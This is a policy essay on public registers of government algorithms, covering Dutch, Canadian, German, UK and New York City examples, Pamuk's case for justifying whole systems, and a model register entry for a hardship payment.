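A benefit applicant could learn from this entry who has formal authority over her case and where to start a complaint. She would find it much harder to judge the caseworker's effective authority. One participant pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any departure from Avola in writing, and that quality-assurance staff check the justification. This requirement could be a sensible safeguard against favouritism, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than departing from it.

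The complaints procedure has a similar weakness. A city employee told the researchers that complaints go to the caseworker responsible. Suppose a man's former flatmate still appears at his address in the population records, so Avola counts two incomes and recommends refusal. The caseworker who accepted that recommendation would also receive his complaint. If the caseworker corrects the file, the man gets his benefit, but the next person whose address record is out of date will have the same problem unless somebody notices the pattern.

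The city let De Troya and colleagues read its fundamental rights assessment, which the public can get only by requesting it. In answer to a question about which measures of error the city used, whoever completed the form wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they attributed the thin answers to a lack of staff and expertise. Their account of how a wrongful refusal could happen comes from a hypothetical safety analysis, not from real cases. Still, a reader who sees "Yes" beside "fundamental rights assessment" will probably expect a more thorough assessment than this one.

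### What 409 Canadian entries omit

Canada's government released its first federal AI Register in November 2025. It covers 409 systems at 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Each entry has fields such as the system's purpose, intended users, developer, data sources and results.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of the register so far. The researchers counted the answers in the structured fields, then coded the written descriptions. They used an existing framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion of the people who use it. One researcher coded the entries first, then all four discussed the unclear cases and revised the codes together. The researchers looked for what the descriptions left out as well as what they emphasised.

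They didn't calculate how closely independent coders would have agreed, and their findings about omissions rely more on interpretation than on counts. The figures from the structured fields are therefore more reliable than the claim that entries "rarely" mention training, though the examples support that claim.

The most striking example is the Canada Border Services Agency's name-matching tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, so a flagged traveller can't tell whether the officer had to search her or could have let her through.

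Das and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. Entries for tools that need skilled users, such as security screening tools, rarely describe how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a failure. Some entries acknowledge uncertainty by calling a system a pilot, but others don't indicate that it could be wrong. One tool uses image recognition to verify identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but its entry leaves out what happens to someone whose photograph is blurred.

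About 86% of the systems are intended for government employees. Many of these are ordinary office tools for translating, summarising or searching documents, but some affect the public. Border officers, for example, use the name-matching tool, which flags travellers. Because the percentage is based on who operates each system, it doesn't show how many systems play a part in decisions about the public. A field for the people affected would be more useful for that.

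Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that visa officers use, doesn't appear in the register under that name. Das and colleagues regard this as a serious omission. The immigration department maintains that Chinook contains no AI, which is a plausible defence. But if that explains the absence, the register's scope is at fault. An AI register wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging either. The Dutch city's register covers algorithms, not just AI, and includes Avola, which only applies fixed rules.

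### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany has no national register. The closest thing is the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (marketplace of AI possibilities), or MaKI, where federal bodies can choose to describe their systems. Peljto and colleagues audited it, along with a larger platform that mainly promotes AI in research and industry. They turned a published proposal for a German register into a checklist and marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or, if an outsider couldn't tell, "no access".

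The researchers acknowledge that their method counts every item equally, so a missing logo weighs as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. Their individual findings are more useful than the totals. MaKI has fields for data protection assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given. Readers can't comment on a particular entry. The federal criminal police have no entries, despite credible reports that police forces use AI.

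The United Kingdom has gone further in making publication compulsory. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. For tools that help civil servants make quicker decisions, the records also describe the role of trained staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. This comes closer to stating who holds authority than most Canadian entries do, although the department writes the description itself.

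| Register | Published records | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal | 409 in the first release (November 2025) | How staff use or override the output, their training, likely errors |
| Germany, MaKI | 115 active systems and 205 planned or retired (May 2026) | Voluntary; no completed data protection assessments among the systems analysed |
| Netherlands, one city | 18 systems in use and 2 retired | Who commissioned a tool; what the risk assessments found |
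| United Kingdom | 125 (April 2026) | Councils and many other public bodies need not publish |

These totals are a poor guide to which government is most open. Only 39% of the Canadian systems, about 160, were in production, which is not far above MaKI's 115. A government can also enlarge its register by listing every translation tool while leaving out a system that people worry about.

OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the UK government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, records of all the relevant tools it had identified in its departments by March 2025. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to publish. It also lets departments withhold information that might harm law enforcement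 or commercial interests, or help people game a process.

The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022. Peljto and colleagues cite earlier research by the Dutch scholar Esther Nieuwenhuizen, which found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The city that uses Avola is among the more conscientious by that standard.

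The EU's AI Act will add a public database of high-risk systems, but systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that the public can't see. If a European visa office used high-risk software to sort applications as Canada does, an applicant might not be able to learn from the database that the software existed.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a similar requirement for private employers. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion has had to pay for an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates. The city has no central register of these audits, so a job seeker has to check each employer's website.

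The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

Suppose two employers use the same scoring software and both give its score 40% of the weight in hiring. The first gives the CV and an interview 30% each, while the second gives an interview 45% and references 15%. Only the first employer has to publish an audit.

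New York's test, like the EU court's test for credit scores, is a test of effective authority. But in New York the employer applies the test to itself, and a candidate normally can't see the weights.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, much as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time.

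An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, so the figures can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

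(The search also had practical limits. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it says little about warehouses or restaurants.)

The published audits look suspiciously good. Their main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's ratio is

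$$\frac{42/100}{50/100} = 0.84$$

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits fell below that. The tools may be fair, but some employers may also have withheld low ratios. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but an employer that posts one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Its lawyers may reasonably think a fine of up to $1,500 a day for not publishing is the smaller risk.

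Even a candidate who finds an audit learns little about who decided. The audit's ratios describe how the tool treats groups, not how much a recruiter relied on it or whether the recruiter could have ignored it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Local Law 144 doesn't let candidates sue. Their remedy is to complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

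In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

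A low number of complaints is very hard to interpret, because the test calls showed that a candidate who called would probably have reached the wrong office. The Cornell researchers knew of no complaints when they published. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would help to show what a tool does. To learn how much recruiters rely on it, the department would also need to interview them, which it has said it will do in some cases.

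According to City & State (2026), a separate state audit found that the city government also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list, published in March, had a record number of entries.

### Whom registers help

Public registers are easier to justify as a resource for a few experts, who can help everyone else, than as something affected people will read themselves. Few people who have just lost a benefit will open a register, and fewer will work through its technical fields.

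Suppose a city's welfare software affects 20,000 people a year and only 20 of them read its entry in the public register. If one of the 20, a welfare adviser, notices that the software uses old address records and persuades the city to update them, everyone with an out-of-date address benefits, though most of them will never know that the register exists.

Even incomplete registers can help outsiders find missing information. Das and colleagues could point out that Chinook was missing because there was a register to check. The Avola entry contains only a "Yes" for the fundamental rights assessment, but a journalist can use that to work out which document to request.

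Registers can also improve an authority's own conduct. Nieuwenhuizen found that having to complete an entry prompted officials to ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". A Robodebt official who had to fill in a field for legal basis might have had to find the 2014 advice, but might also have just written "social security law".

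However, Dutch oversight bodies and watchdogs told Nieuwenhuizen that the information in registers was of limited use to them. This is a serious problem for the argument from expert readers, since these are the readers it relies on. They need error rates, assessments and the names of responsible bodies more than further statements about efficiency. They also need to be able to find the information. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to locate or uninformative.

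A deeper criticism is that seeing a system does little for people who cannot challenge it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that transparency is meaningful only when people can act on what they understand. Smith (2025) adds in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that public bodies and their private contractors often divide the decisions between them, so a reader may find no single organisation to hold responsible. An authority can then cite its register as proof of openness while nothing changes for the people affected.

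This is right about many existing entries, but it doesn't follow that a register needs its own appeals body, since courts, ombudsmen, elected councils and newspapers already exist. South African campaigners could challenge the automated checks on grant applicants because the government had set them out in published regulations. An entry can direct a complaint to someone with the power to act on it. To do that, it needs to separate complaints about wrong facts from complaints about a bad rule, which the Avola entry doesn't do.

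### Pamuk's case for justifying the whole system

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that officials should justify the system as a whole by publicly defending what they set it up to achieve, how well it does that, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. In her view, governments mostly explain why a person got a particular result or how a model weighs its inputs instead.

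Pamuk objects to counterfactuals, the "you would have qualified if" explanations that the EU's top court has suggested for credit decisions. They help people get what they want, but she argues that they also give the state power over how people live. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents they could keep their child if they moved house or sought mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question whether the advice made sense.

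Technical disclosure has a different drawback. It mostly empowers the experts who can interpret it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the software that helps its staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. It published data and methods and invited outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool reduces racial bias. Pamuk complains that county officials have never publicly defended the choices behind the tool to the families most affected.

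Her most persuasive example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in Britain after the pandemic forced the cancellation of school-leaving exams. It used each school's past results and its teachers' rankings of their pupils, but no machine learning. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. People could then connect a political choice to the students it had harmed. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

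Pamuk thinks the algorithm broke no law and would have passed Lazar's tests of legitimate power, since the education secretary had authorised it and it followed clear rules. The public objected that it was unfair to state schools, which was a political judgment. Her proposal therefore adds a justification to Lazar's audit trail, so that the record shows who had the right to decide, how that person used it and who lost out.

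It is less certain that the justification caused the outcry. Students across the country received their grades at about the same time and could compare them within hours. People refused a benefit or a visa get their letters one by one and have no easy way to find out that others like them were refused too. That makes figures for whole groups more necessary in those cases, but it also means publishing them may not produce a protest. Pamuk accepts that her proposal depends on an attentive public and some way to punish officials who can't defend what they did.

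Officials may also give flattering reasons. "To improve accuracy and fairness" is a kind of justification, but it is of little use to anyone. Officials should publish figures alongside their reasons, including the number of people who lose out.

### A model entry

The example entry below is for a €600 hardship payment in an invented city. The software applies fixed rules, but the same fields would suit a machine-learning model.

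| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the software does | Checks income, savings and household size, then recommends paying or refusing. It uses fixed rules and does not learn from past cases. |
| Who set the rules | The council's finance committee. On 3 March 2026 it cut the savings limit from €3,000 to €2,000 to stay within budget. [Link to minutes] |
| Who can change them | Only the finance committee, which next reviews the limit in October 2026. The software company cannot change it. |
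| Who gains and who loses | The lower limit saves about €240,000 a year. About 400 households a year no longer qualify, 260 of them pensioners. |
| Who decides your case | A caseworker, who can overrule the software if your records are wrong or you owe your savings in rent. The caseworker cannot otherwise ignore the limit. |
| How often it is wrong | In 2025 the software recommended 1,500 refusals and caseworkers overruled 90. An outside auditor rechecked 200 of the other 1,410 at random and found 12 mistakes. Appeals corrected 20. |
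| If your facts are wrong | Call the review team. A caseworker who has not seen your file will reply within ten working days. |
| If you think the rule is wrong | Write to the committee clerk. The committee publishes objections and its replies every three months. You can also go to the ombudsman. |
| Who answers for the system | The alderman for social affairs, who approved it in 2024. |

A pensioner with €2,400 in savings could see from this that the caseworker probably can't help her, that the committee could, and that she would have qualified in February. A reporter could estimate from the 12 mistakes in the sample of 200 that about 85 of the 1,410 refusals were wrong, and that appeals had corrected fewer than a quarter of those. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be 50 or 150, but the estimate is still a much better starting point than a statement that a human always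 decides.

The entry names offices rather than junior staff, who might otherwise be blamed for the committee's rule. It also includes the limit, despite the risk of gaming, because people need to know the conditions to apply sensibly for a payment, and councils usually publish them anyway. For a fraud detection tool, the city could leave out the threshold but keep every line about who decides.

The city would have to keep old versions of the entry, with dates. Otherwise a person refused in February would find the March rule and draw the wrong conclusion about her case. The German proposal that Peljto and colleagues used for their checklist includes this kind of record, and keeping one takes very little work once the software supports it.

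The auditor's review takes more work. One person would need five weeks to check 200 files at an hour each, which is a burden for a city that struggles to complete its risk assessments. A small authority could check 50 and accept a rougher estimate. It could also reasonably do less for a translation tool and spend the time on the few systems that affect people's income, housing or right to stay.

Someone outside the department should also check whether the entry is true. An inspector could ask a few caseworkers when they last overruled the software and what happened afterwards. An easier test is to call the review team's number with a made-up problem and see who answers, much as the comptroller's staff did in New York.
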